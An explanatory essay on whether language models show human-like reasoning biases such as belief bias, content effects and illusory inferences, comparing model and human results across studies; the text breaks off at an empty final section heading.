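# Human-like reasoning biases in large language models, and whether to remove them or use them

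## Valid answers and human answers: two standards for judging a model

Large language models are computer programs that learn to produce text from a huge amount of human writing. People reason well much of the time, but psychologists have spent decades collecting problems that most people get wrong in the same way. Language models also get some of these problems wrong, and some of their mistakes are the typical human ones. Whether that is a defect or useful depends largely on what the answer is for.

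Suppose that in some town no violinists are plumbers, all plumbers belong to the swimming club, and there is at least one plumber. It follows that some club members are not violinists, because the plumbers are members and none of them plays the violin. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) drew on human data in which only 3% of responses to a problem of the same form gave this answer. Most people given such a problem conclude instead that no violinists belong to the club, which doesn't follow, because a violinist who isn't a plumber could also be a member.

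Whether a language model should give the valid answer or the human answer depends on what the user needs it for. A club secretary working out who may be on the membership list needs the valid answer, while a psychologist who wants to predict what the next hundred volunteers will write needs the human one.

### Norms, biases and shortcuts

The secretary and the psychologist are applying different norms, or standards for judging an answer. The secretary's norm is logic, which requires a valid inference, one whose conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. For estimates and gambles, the usual norms are probability theory and expected value (the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability). *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) defines a rational reasoner as one that follows the rules of logic and probability.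 Not everyone accepts so strict a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* surveys many accounts of effective behaviour that don't assume perfect rationality, and some of these cover how people ought to reason, not only how they do. Anyone who calls an answer wrong should therefore say which norm they are using.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated norm, as opposed to random error. If five people guess the weight of a 100-kilogram crate at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 kilograms, most of them are wrong but their errors cancel out. If all five guess about 120, they share a bias. Language models also make random errors, so Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave each problem to each model ten times. They found that the same model could be right on one run and wrong on the next. A single wrong answer from a model is therefore poor evidence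 of a bias.

Many biases come from heuristics, or mental shortcuts. Tang and Kejriwal (2024), in *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, give the example of someone who has just seen a plane crash on the news and now overestimates the chance of one. Vivid cases come to mind easily, and judging by them is called the availability heuristic. Shops exploit another shortcut, anchoring, when they print the old price beside the new one, because the first number pulls the buyer's idea of a fair price towards it. According to the textbook chapter *Biases in Our Decision Process*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that heuristics help people cope with complicated surroundings, and that biases are the predictable errors that come with them.

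The word "bias" also has a more familiar meaning, prejudice against groups of people. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) separates cognitive biases from the cultural, ethnic and gender biases that models also pick up from human text, and *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) likewise distinguishes cognitive from social biases. The distinction matters here because nobody who proposes using human-like biases is proposing to use prejudice. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) say that racial and gender prejudice should be kept out of models, but that other biases can help decision-making and are essential for modelling human behaviour accurately.

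A model has a human-like bias when its answers depart from a norm in the same direction as people's answers do, and under the same conditions. *CogBias* (2026), a test set for such biases, uses the term but explicitly warns that it describes behaviour resembling human bias, not the process behind that behaviour.

### How a model comes by its answers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as the first stage of building a model and the one that uses the most data. In this stage, a language model learns from billions or trillions of examples to predict the next piece of a text from what precedes it. The resulting base model continues a passage the way such passages tend to continue. If human writers tend to follow a pair of premises with an unsound conclusion, a model that predicts the text accurately will produce that conclusion too.

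Developers then fine-tune the model. They may train it further on chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses, or use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more frequent by rewarding them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects the preferences of human raters. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, the reward can instead depend on whether the answer is correct. The two kinds of reward may favour different answers to the violinist problem, because a rater who shares the common error may well prefer the wrong answer, while a program that checks the logic will reject it.

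The last factor is whether the model writes out its reasoning. Eisape and colleagues got 2023 models to do so by telling them to think step by step. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering without being told to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A system without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and then explained away each line that did not fit. A reasoning system tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. Some human errors are similar first answers that a second look would correct, so a result about biases means little unless we know whether the model wrote out any steps.

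### Where accuracy and human-likeness conflict

Eisape and colleagues found that the larger models in Google's PaLM 2 family reasoned more accurately than people but still made several characteristic human errors. They describe human-likeness and accuracy as two central aims of artificial intelligence that are in tension. They hypothesise that accuracy matters more in most applications, with the notable exception of cognitive modelling, where researchers build systems that reason like people in order to understand how people reason. Their experiments did not test this hypothesis.

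How sharp the tension is depends on the problems. Let *c* be the share of problems in some collection on which the typical human answer is also the valid one. On those a model can meet both standards with a single answer. On the others it can meet at most one. If *A* is the share of problems the model answers validly and *H* the share on which it gives the typical human answer, then

*A* + *H* ≤ 2*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + *c*.

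When *c* is 0.6, a model that always meets one standard, either validity or agreement with the typical person, meets the other on only 60% of the problems. When *c* is 0.95, the two standards conflict on only 5% of them.

The evidence includes both situations. On the syllogisms (arguments from two premises, like the one about the violinists) that Eisape and colleagues used, people were right only about half the time, and their answers correlated relatively weakly with those of an imaginary perfect logician. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 language models on *CogGym*, a collection of 258 published psychology experiments. These experiments are closer to the other situation. On the eleven that had accuracy scores, people averaged 0.79 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.73, a difference that could be due to chance. The better the model did relative to people, the more closely its answers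 followed theirs. But eleven is a small number, and the team deliberately chose experiments on which people perform close to the best possible level, where one would expect the two aims to agree.

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) describes the same conflict in ordinary reading. People read a word faster when it is predictable, so a model's estimate of each word's predictability should forecast reading times. Up to about 2022, models that were better at predicting the next word also forecast reading times better, but since then the relation has reversed. Current models predict upcoming words too well. For instance, they can complete a sentence about Elvis Presley's birthplace with "Tupelo", which many readers could not do. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of twelve, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on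 as many as 15 trillion. Predicting better than people do is harmless or welcome in many applications, but it is a fault in a model of human readers. The syllogism study, on which Linzen was also a senior author, reached much the same conclusion three years earlier.

Ying and colleagues argue for extending the exception beyond cognitive modelling. They argue that there is no independent standard of correctness for what is morally permissible, socially appropriate or funny, and that the only sensible way to judge a model on these questions is to compare its answers with the distribution of answers people give. There is such a standard for proving theorems or predicting protein structures, and copying human errors in those tasks may do harm.

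### Four grades of human-likeness

"The model reasons like a person" can mean at least four things, each more demanding than the one before.

The weakest grade of similarity is an equal error rate, where the model is wrong as often as people are. Ying and colleagues call this "human-level" and keep "human-like" for similarity in the pattern of answers. At the next grade, the model's wrong answers are the ones people typically give. Error composition measures this as the share of a model's wrong answers that are the typical human ones. At a stronger grade, the model responds to changes as people do, so whatever makes a problem easier or harder for people, or shifts them from one wrong answer to another, does the same to the model. At the strongest grade, the model reaches its answers by the same underlying process as people.

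The two standards can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people answer the violinist problem, and another 100 answer a version with a reminder that violinists are free to join clubs. Three models answer each version 100 times.

| | Original: valid / typical error / other error | With reminder: valid / typical error / other error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40 / 50 / 10 | 70 / 25 / 5 |
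| Model A | 40 / 5 / 55 | 40 / 5 / 55 |
| Model B | 40 / 50 / 10 | 40 / 50 / 10 |
| Model C | 40 / 50 / 10 | 70 / 25 / 5 |

On the original wording, people and models are all wrong 60 times in 100, so comparing accuracy alone would show no difference. But 50 of the people's 60 errors are the typical one, an error composition of 83%, compared with 5 of 60, or 8%, for Model A. Model A matches people only in its error rate. Model B makes the typical error in the same proportion as people, but the reminder that helps people has no effect on it. Model C matches people on both versions, though the table doesn't show how, since a program that drew its answers from stored human results would produce the same row.

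Some real models have resembled Model A. Eisape and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 models were about as accurate as people overall but failed on some syllogisms that people find easy. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested seven models from 2023 on twelve classic problems, scoring answers separately for correctness and human-likeness. GPT-3.5 was wrong on roughly 66% of its attempts but gave the typical human error on only 22%, so its error composition was about a third. This figure was below 40% for all seven models. All of these models are long out of date, and the results are useful mainly for showing that error rates can mislead.

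*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared people with two reasoning models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. Both models beat the estimated human average of 59.9%. The paper then examined the errors on 56 puzzles where people and every version of the models had made mistakes. Statistical classifiers could tell human errors from machine errors with varying success, and the weaker models' errors were easier to tell from people's.

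Evidence is mixed on whether models respond to changes as people do. *Human-Aligned Bench* (2025) tested models that take images as well as text, and found that their accuracy on verbal problems fell as the problems became harder for people, while their accuracy on visual problems stayed fairly level. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models instructed to act like people reproduced human biases accurately, but in most cases they did not reproduce how those biases shift under mental load, a pattern close to Model B's. In contrast, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in a problem about cause and effect, so that a different answer became correct, led people and models to make similar mistakes.

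*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* takes this as a sign of shared mechanisms, which would be the strongest grade. *CogBias* holds that the mechanisms differ fundamentally, with models relying on statistical regularities in text and people on shortcuts shaped by evolution and limited mental resources. It will be hard to settle the matter from answers alone. Ying and colleagues use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the steps it follows and its physical form to point out that a machine can resemble people in one of these respects and not in the others. Even someone who only wants predictions has reason to care about the process when the predictions concern situations in which nobody has tested people, because a shared process is then the best reason to expect the model's answers to keep matching people's.

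### The case for using the biases

If human-likeness is sometimes the aim, a model's human-like errors might be worth keeping for the occasions when it is. Several authors come near to saying so. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi mention collaboration between people and machines as a place where replicating human biases may help, and Ying and colleagues add the simulation of participants in research. The full argument, reconstructed here from such remarks, needs four premises:

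1. On some tasks the right answer is what people would conclude.
2. On those tasks a system that shares human tendencies does better than one that reasons by the rules.
3. The tendencies of present models are close enough to people's.
4. Developers can keep the tendencies for those tasks without harming tasks where validity matters.

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. Predicting what volunteers will write is an obvious example, and Ying and colleagues give less obvious ones. They had 117 people judge items from nine widely used tests of AI systems, most of them about social or moral judgement, and the participants agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time on average. One item asked whether the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is supportive. The official answer was no, but the participants' average rating was 69 on a scale where 100 meant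 definitely supportive. If such a test is meant to show whether a model understands remarks as people do, then people's judgement is the standard and the answer key is wrong.

Premise 2 matters because a model might predict a human tendency without having it. A psychologist who never falls for the violinist problem can still predict that most volunteers will, and a model that always answers it validly might do the same if asked what most people would say. So besides showing that the task is about human conclusions, one has to show that sharing the tendency predicts them better than knowledge of the tendency does. Oh and Linzen offer some support from reading, where models trained on less text than usual, and so presumably with less knowledge, fit human reading times better. This doesn't settle whether the same holds for reasoning and choice.

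CogGym provides the broadest measurement for premise 3. For each experiment, Wu and colleagues computed R², the share of the variation in people's average answers that a model's average answers account for, where 1 is a perfect fit. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments presented as text. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other half gave 0.93, after a correction for sample size. Larger models fit better, but the fit has improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and programming over the same period. The newest models in the comparison date from April 2026. The human-like biases may also be disappearing. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the expected errors on the classic tests of bias, which would leave no human-like bias to use on those problems.

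Premise 4 requires control over when a bias operates. *CogBias* tested activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal numerical states while it runs. This reduced biases only partly, and the side effects differed between families of biases. The experiments left out reasoning models and the best-known commercial models, and they aimed to remove biases, not to switch them on and off. A developer could instead maintain two models, one to reason validly and one to imitate people, but would then have to decide which model should receive each question. That is difficult because the violinist problem is worded the same whether a club secretary or a psychologist asks it.

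## Content effects: when believable conclusions are judged valid

What anyone knows about violinists and plumbers neither helps nor hinders them with the puzzle about the swimming club. But most arguments concern things people already have beliefs about, and the beliefs can get in the way of the logic. Compare these two:

1. All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. Therefore penguins can fly.
2. All spiders have eight legs. Tarantulas have eight legs. Therefore tarantulas are spiders.

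The first argument is valid, because if all birds could fly, penguins could too. Its conclusion is false only because its first premise is false. The second is invalid, although every sentence in it is true. The same reasoning would make scorpions spiders, because they also have eight legs. People nevertheless tend to reject arguments like the one about penguins and accept arguments like the one about tarantulas, which psychologists call belief bias. It is the best-known content effect, a change in judgements of validity caused by how believable or familiar the subject matter is.

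In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time, according to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024). Participants also rejected some valid arguments because the conclusions were unbelievable, but this effect was somewhat weaker.

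### Wason's four cards

Familiar subject matter can also help. In a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1968, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Participants must decide which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

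Only a card with a D on one side and some number other than 3 on the other would break the rule. The D may have the wrong number behind it and the 7 may have a D behind it, so one has to turn over both. The F can't break the rule whatever its number, and the 3 can't either, because the rule doesn't require a D behind every 3. Most of Wason's participants chose the D, but they were much more likely to add the 3 than the 7.

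In another version of the task, each card stands for a person, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. The correct answer is to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. Many more people get this right, even though the logical problem is the same, with beer replacing the D, soda the F, 25 the 3 and 16 the 7.

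A realistic story doesn't always help. Lampinen and colleagues cite several studies in which people did poorly even with plausible rules. In another study they cite, even mathematics students and academic mathematicians solved the arbitrary version less than half the time. Some accounts hold that people's usual choices are reasonable by a norm other than formal logic.

### The first comparisons with people

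The founding study of content effects in language models appeared in stages. Lampinen and colleagues posted *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) at first without any human participants, then collected human answers in 2023 and published the final version in 2024. They wrote new problems, because a model might have met the classic ones in its training text. There were three tasks:

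- **Simple comparisons.** One item began "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are" and offered "smaller than seas" and "bigger than seas" as endings. Another version started from the false premise that seas are smaller, so that the logical ending contradicted common knowledge.
- **Syllogisms.** The team wrote twelve sets of four arguments. Each set used the same three terms to make a valid and an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, and one of each with an unbelievable conclusion.
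- **Wason's task.** Twelve rules were realistic, for instance that passengers travelling outside the US must have shown a passport. Twelve were arbitrary, for instance that cards with a plural word must have a positive emotion.

Every task also had a version with nonsense words. The main experiments used DeepMind's Chinchilla, two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 fine-tuned to follow instructions (Flan-PaLM 2), and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The human participants were 985 people in the UK.

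The effect of content depended on how hard the task was. On the comparisons, people and models were nearly always right, and the team detected no effect of content on accuracy. On the syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when valid conclusions were believable and invalid ones were unbelievable. For each of them, a difference that large would arise by chance at most 1% of the time. People and models mostly accepted believable conclusions whether or not they followed from the premises. Validity affected the judgments of people and three of the models more when the conclusion was unbelievable, but this was not true of Chinchilla or the smaller PaLM 2.

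On Wason's task, realistic rules clearly helped people, Chinchilla, the larger PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The evidence was marginal for the other two models. Participants had to choose exactly two cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. People overall did not do significantly better than that, but the large models generally did. Lampinen and colleagues tried several early Gemini models on the syllogisms and the card task and got similar results, but all of these models are now long out of date.

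Eisape and colleagues, whose 2023 study supplied the pattern of answers to the violinist problem, looked for human reasoning habits unrelated to belief. They chose terms with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers. Suppose some hunters are analysts and all analysts are swimmers. It follows both that some hunters are swimmers and that some swimmers are hunters. People prefer the first wording, which keeps the order in which the premises introduce the terms. If the premises instead run from analysts to hunters and from swimmers to analysts, people prefer conclusions that start with the swimmers. Psychologists call this the figural effect. All four sizes of PaLM 2 showed it in the same direction as people and somewhat more strongly, and Meta's Llama 2 models showed it too.

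The PaLM 2 models also made some of the same errors as people. People who get a hard syllogism wrong usually give different wrong answers, but on a few syllogisms they agree on one, such as the conclusion that the violinists can't belong to the club. The three clearest cases of this in people also stood out in the PaLM 2 results, and the larger models were somewhat more prone to such errors than the smaller ones.

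On other syllogisms, the larger models did much better than people. For example, if some analysts are hunters and no analysts are swimmers, then some hunters are not swimmers. People did barely better than guessing on syllogisms of this form, while the two largest PaLM 2 models were substantially more accurate. Across the 27 types of syllogism from which something follows, the best of the four models reached about 75% accuracy, against roughly 50% for people. These figures exclude the other 37 types, for which the right response is "nothing follows". People are reluctant to give that response, and the models almost never gave it.

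### Testing newer models

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models, the newest from 2025, on 160 syllogisms. They labelled each syllogism as valid or invalid, and its conclusion as believable or unbelievable. Six models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time, led by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 99.6%. To measure belief bias, they subtracted accuracy on syllogisms where the two labels conflicted from accuracy on those where the labels agreed. Twelve of the 14 models had a positive score, and the average was 10.8 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Zhipu's GLM-4.6 all scored below 2 points, while Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B scored 46.9.

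That last figure overstates the effect of belief. Half of the 160 arguments used nonsense words, and the study counted their conclusions as unbelievable. By the study's item counts, a program that called every argument invalid would be right on 64 of the 82 arguments where validity and believability agreed and on only 20 of the 78 where they conflicted, which would give it a "belief bias" of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B behaved much like such a program, since it accepted only 16% of the valid arguments. A model that rejected arguments at the same rates but ignored believability would score about 43 points, so belief accounts for only about 4 points of Llama's score. The near-zero scores of the best models don't have this problem, because a model that is almost always right can show little bias of any kind.

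Poddar and colleagues also conclude that the best models struggle to judge plausibility, because the models' answers matched the believability labels only about 52% of the time. But the models were asked only whether the conclusion followed, and a perfect judge of validity would match the believability labels on 82 of the 160 arguments, or 51%.

A cleaner measurement comes from Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They built 1,280 syllogisms about familiar categories, half with true conclusions and half with false ones, and left out nonsense words. One valid argument with a false conclusion runs: all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats. They defined the content effect as

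CE = ½[(*A*(valid, true) − *A*(valid, false)) + (*A*(invalid, false) − *A*(invalid, true))],

where *A* is accuracy and "true" and "false" describe the conclusion. If plausibility has no influence, CE is 0. If it decides every answer, CE is 1. The team tested ten models from three families and reported two from Alibaba's Qwen family in detail, first answering directly and then writing out their reasoning.

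| Accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, with steps | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Content effect (CE) | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

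Models from 2024 and 2025 still had a substantial content effect when they answered immediately, but it nearly disappeared when they reasoned in writing. Poddar and colleagues found no significant benefit from telling models to think step by step, but their prompt also required a one-word answer, which left many models little room to write out steps. Some models, including the Gemini 2.5 models, could still have reasoned, because they can do so before giving the final answer.

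### The SemEval competition

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, devoted Task 11 of its 2026 edition to separating content from formal reasoning. Competitors received English training examples labelled for validity and plausibility. One example argues that not all canines are fish and no fish are mammals, so every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. In the simplest of the four subtasks, competitors judged whether English syllogisms were valid. Another added irrelevant premises, and competitors had to identify the relevant ones. The other two repeated these exercises in twelve languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.

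The ranking rewarded accuracy and penalised content effects (CE). *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) gives the combined score as accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + CE)), with both quantities in percentage points. The competition measured CE differently from Bertolazzi and colleagues, averaging the gap between plausible and implausible arguments with the gap between valid and invalid ones, so a general tendency to answer "valid" also lowered an entry's score.

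Fu, He and colleagues (2026) scored a perfect 100 on the English validity subtask. Their system used fixed text patterns and a language model to identify the form of each argument, then looked it up in a table of the 24 classically valid forms. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also reduced arguments to their structure. In contrast, *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) used only small language models, trained on a mixture of ordinary and symbolic language, and its best score was 27.80. Because the table determined validity in Fu, He and colleagues' system, the perfect score shows only that a language model can reliably extract the form of an argument.

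Kartáč and colleagues' entry split the work between Qwen3 4B, a small reasoning model that translated each sentence into logical notation, and a theorem prover that decided whether the conclusion followed. On their validation examples, this gave 96% accuracy and a content effect of 2.3 points. When the same model judged the original arguments by itself, accuracy was 84% and the content effect was 14.7 points. When it judged its own translations, accuracy was 79% and the content effect was 20.2 points. The formulas still contained words such as "computer" as labels, which may be why the notation alone did not reduce the content effect.

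In the competition itself the entry was 95.3% accurate, had a content effect of 3.2 points and came 19th of 35 on the English validity subtask. Kartáč and colleagues argue that small differences in the ranking mean little. The test had only 191 arguments, about 48 of each kind, so a few random errors can look like a content effect. For a system with accuracy *a* and no bias, they calculate an expected measured effect of about

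200 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) / (π*N*)),

where *N* is the number of arguments of each kind. At 98% accuracy that comes to 2.3 points, enough to cut the combined score to about 45. In their simulations, only four submissions to this subtask had a content effect larger than chance would readily produce.

### What happens inside the models

Two studies looked inside the models for the source of the effect. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019. They gave it the text "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and measured how strongly it favoured C over B as the next word. They looked for a circuit, a small set of components that is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. To test a candidate, they replaced the outputs of chosen components with average values and checked whether the model still favoured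 C.

The circuit they found corrects an initial error. Early components favour B because "all A are" preceded B earlier in the text, and the model tends to repeat such sequences. Other components detect that B has occurred twice, and one of them suppresses it. Later components carry C forward, and C becomes the favoured continuation. The circuit also worked when the researchers replaced letters with numbers, or "All ... are" with "Each ... is".

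They then replaced the letters with familiar words. The circuit was still necessary, and when the premises were true, as with men, humans and mortality, keeping only the circuit restored most of the model's performance. When a premise was false ("All people are blond"), keeping only the circuit was not enough. A further test suggested that world knowledge was the reason. The subject of the argument should not affect whether the model prefers C to B, and replacing it changed the average preference by less than 1% when the subject was a letter, but by about 300% when it was a word.

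On this account, belief bias in GPT-2 Medium comes from components that interfere with a mechanism that ignores content. But the model reasoned poorly. Kim and colleagues tested it on 15 valid forms, and its accuracy was above 60% on only four of them and 4% on the hardest. The circuit was necessary and sufficient on those four forms and one other. They found similar patterns in several other models, but these were also tiny by 2026 standards, with around a billion parameters or fewer.

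Bertolazzi and colleagues studied how larger models represent "valid" and "plausible". They recorded each model's internal numerical states just before it answered. They subtracted the average state before "invalid" from the average before "valid" to get a direction for validity, and used a separate task with true and false statements to get a direction for plausibility. In the two Qwen models, the cosine similarity of these directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction had a similarity of between −0.17 and 0.13 with directions for two other yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a request is harmful.

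The overlap affects the models' answers. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's states, or subtracting it, while the model was judging an argument often flipped its verdict on validity. The validity direction could likewise change verdicts on whether a statement was true. Both effects were strong only in some of the later layers. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, content effects were larger when the two directions were more closely aligned.

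Finally, the researchers tried to separate the models' judgements of validity and plausibility. They subtracted the average state during the plausibility task from the average during the validity task, then added 1.5 times the difference to the models' states as they judged arguments. In Qwen2.5-32B the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The steered model made nearly as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on plausibility.

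### How human-like is the effect?

The best models of 2025 make almost no errors on syllogisms, so their error rates no longer resemble people's. For weaker and older models, it is more informative to look at which errors they make, but this requires a task with more than one possible wrong answer, which a choice between "valid" and "invalid" doesn't provide. Wason's task offers six pairs of cards. Lampinen and colleagues found that people tended to pick the two cards named in the rule, the equivalents of D and 3. The models did this less often, and more often included the equivalent of the F. This difference depends partly on the scoring. The team counted the answer whose probability the question raised most as the model's choice. When they used the most probable answer instead, some models' errors looked more like people's. The errors that PaLM 2 shared with people on neutral syllogisms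 are better evidence of a human-like pattern, because that task offered eight conclusions as well as "nothing follows".

People and models are most alike in how they respond to changes in the problem. Both were more likely to judge a conclusion valid when it was believable, and even among syllogisms of the same kind, those that people found harder tended to be harder for the models. The models were also less confident on comparisons and syllogisms that people took longer to answer.

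Still, models match people only in part. People's belief bias consists mainly of accepting believable conclusions that don't follow. When answering directly, Qwen3-14B accepted only 9% of such arguments but rejected 39% of the valid ones with false conclusions. Extra thinking also seems to help people and models on different problems. In the Wason experiment, the slowest 15% of participants, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance only on realistic rules, whereas writing out steps helped strong models with arbitrary and nonsense rules. That comparison is rough, because the slow participants chose their own pace and may have differed from the others in ability.

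None of this establishes that models and people reason by the same process. Kim and colleagues point out that GPT-2's error-correcting circuit differs from the way human experts apply logical rules, but people who show belief bias don't reason like experts either. Eisape and colleagues compared their models with a computer simulation of a psychological theory. According to the theory, people imagine a few individuals who fit the premises, draw a conclusion from them and sometimes look for counterexamples. The larger PaLM 2 models answered more like simulated reasoners who often look for counterexamples, even when they answered wrongly. This suggests a shared process, but the study didn't test rival theories.

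Bertolazzi and colleagues found that writing out steps nearly removed the content effect but left the directions for validity and plausibility about as closely aligned as before. A model that reasons validly when it writes out steps may therefore still be biased when it answers immediately. For anyone hoping to use the bias, this may matter more than the question of a shared process. It is unclear whether the immediate answers would predict people's judgements, and Qwen3-14B's tendency to reject valid arguments is a reason to doubt it.

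## Illusory inferences: conclusions that seem to follow and do not

People also draw unsound conclusions about things they have no beliefs about. Suppose two statements are true of a hand of cards:

1. There is an ace and a queen, or there is a king and a jack.
2. There is an ace.

It does not follow that there is a queen, though most people think it does. The hand could consist of an ace, a king and a jack. The king and jack make the first statement true, the ace makes the second true, and there is no queen. The inference is still invalid if "or" means "one or the other but not both", because only the second half of the first statement is true of this hand.

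An illusory inference is a conclusion that most people find compelling although it doesn't follow from the premises. In *Illusory inferences*, Mascarenhas and Koralus (2015) gave 120 people online four problems of this kind and asked what, if anything, followed. Between 90% and 94% drew the illusory conclusion, depending on the problem. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this, because only 13% or 14% drew an invalid conclusion on four control problems, where the second statement ruled a card out. Another study Mascarenhas worked on conveyed the premises through pictures alone, and these still misled people, though less than words did.

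### From a question to a wrong answer

Philipp Koralus and Salvador Mascarenhas explain the error with their erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means question-based). According to the theory, people treat a premise that offers alternatives as a question and the next premise as an answer to it, and they read as much into the answer as they can. In the card problem this takes four steps:

1. The first premise raises a question: does the hand have an ace and a queen, or a king and a jack?
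2. The reasoner takes "there is an ace" as the answer and compares it with the two alternatives.
3. The first alternative includes an ace and the second doesn't mention one, so the reasoner keeps the first and drops the second.
4. The only alternative left includes a queen, so the reasoner concludes that there is a queen.

Under the theory's exact rule for step 3, the reasoner keeps the alternatives that share the most facts with the second premise. If *γ* is the set of facts in an alternative and *δ* is the set of facts in the premise, these are the alternatives with the largest |*γ* ∩ *δ*|. Here the first alternative shares one fact with the premise and the second shares none.

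This step is the mistake, because a hand with a king and a jack may well have an ace too. The reasoner drops that alternative only because it leaves open whether there is an ace. Asking whether there is an ace before taking in the second premise avoids the mistake. That question splits the king-and-jack alternative into one with an ace and one without. The second premise, that there is an ace, then fits two alternatives equally well, and only one of them has a queen, so the reasoner no longer concludes that there is a queen.

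The same procedure also produces good reasoning, such as modus ponens, the valid inference from "if there is an ace, there is a king" and "there is an ace" to "there is a king". On the theory, the conditional raises the question of whether the hand has an ace and a king, or no ace. The second premise then eliminates the no-ace alternative. This is harmless because the premise contradicts that alternative, and no further question can bring it back. For instance, asking whether there is a king only splits the no-ace alternative into two, and the premise contradicts both.

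| | Card problem | Card problem, after asking whether there is an ace | Modus ponens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | ace + queen; king + jack | ace + queen; ace + king + jack; king + jack, no ace | ace + king; no ace |
| Facts shared with "there is an ace" | 1; 0 | 1; 1; 0 | 1; 0 |
| Alternatives kept | ace + queen | ace + queen; ace + king + jack | ace + king |
| Conclusion | a queen (invalid) | nothing about a queen | a king (valid) |

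Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023), in *Humans in Humans Out*, say that a reasoner is in erotetic equilibrium when their judgement would stay the same whatever further questions came up. Judgements made in that state are correct by the standards of logic, probability theory and rational choice, but reaching it often takes too much effort. The theory also covers choices. People are more likely to buy an entertaining video when asked whether to buy it or not than when asked whether to buy it or save the money for other purchases. The second question mentions an alternative that could also be fun.

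### A rival account, and the order of the premises

Mental model theory is an older explanation of the same errors. According to Johnson-Laird and Savary (1999), people build models of the situations that the premises describe, and these models normally represent only what is true, not what is false. In the card problem, people would imagine a hand with an ace and a queen, a hand with a king and a jack, and perhaps a hand with all four. Every imagined hand with an ace also has a queen. They miss the hand with an ace, a king and a jack, where "an ace and a queen" is false although there is an ace.

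The erotetic theory and mental model theory both predict the error, but they differ on the effect of premise order. People can't treat a statement as an answer before a question has been raised, so the erotetic theory predicts fewer errors when "there is an ace" comes first. Mascarenhas and Koralus gave another 120 people the premises in reverse order, and between 81% and 84% drew the illusory conclusion. This drop of about ten percentage points was statistically significant, and Mascarenhas and Koralus knew of no version of mental model theory that would explain it.

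This gives the erotetic theory modest support, since the great majority still made the error. Mascarenhas and Koralus tentatively suggest that these people saw nothing new in the reversed premises and went back over them in the other order. If so, the theory is compatible with a drop of almost any size. Their other experiments showed that "some" can mislead in much the same way as "or". About 40% of people accepted that clostridium produces endospores after being told that some firmicute produces endospores and that clostridium is a firmicute.

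### Learning errors from correct examples

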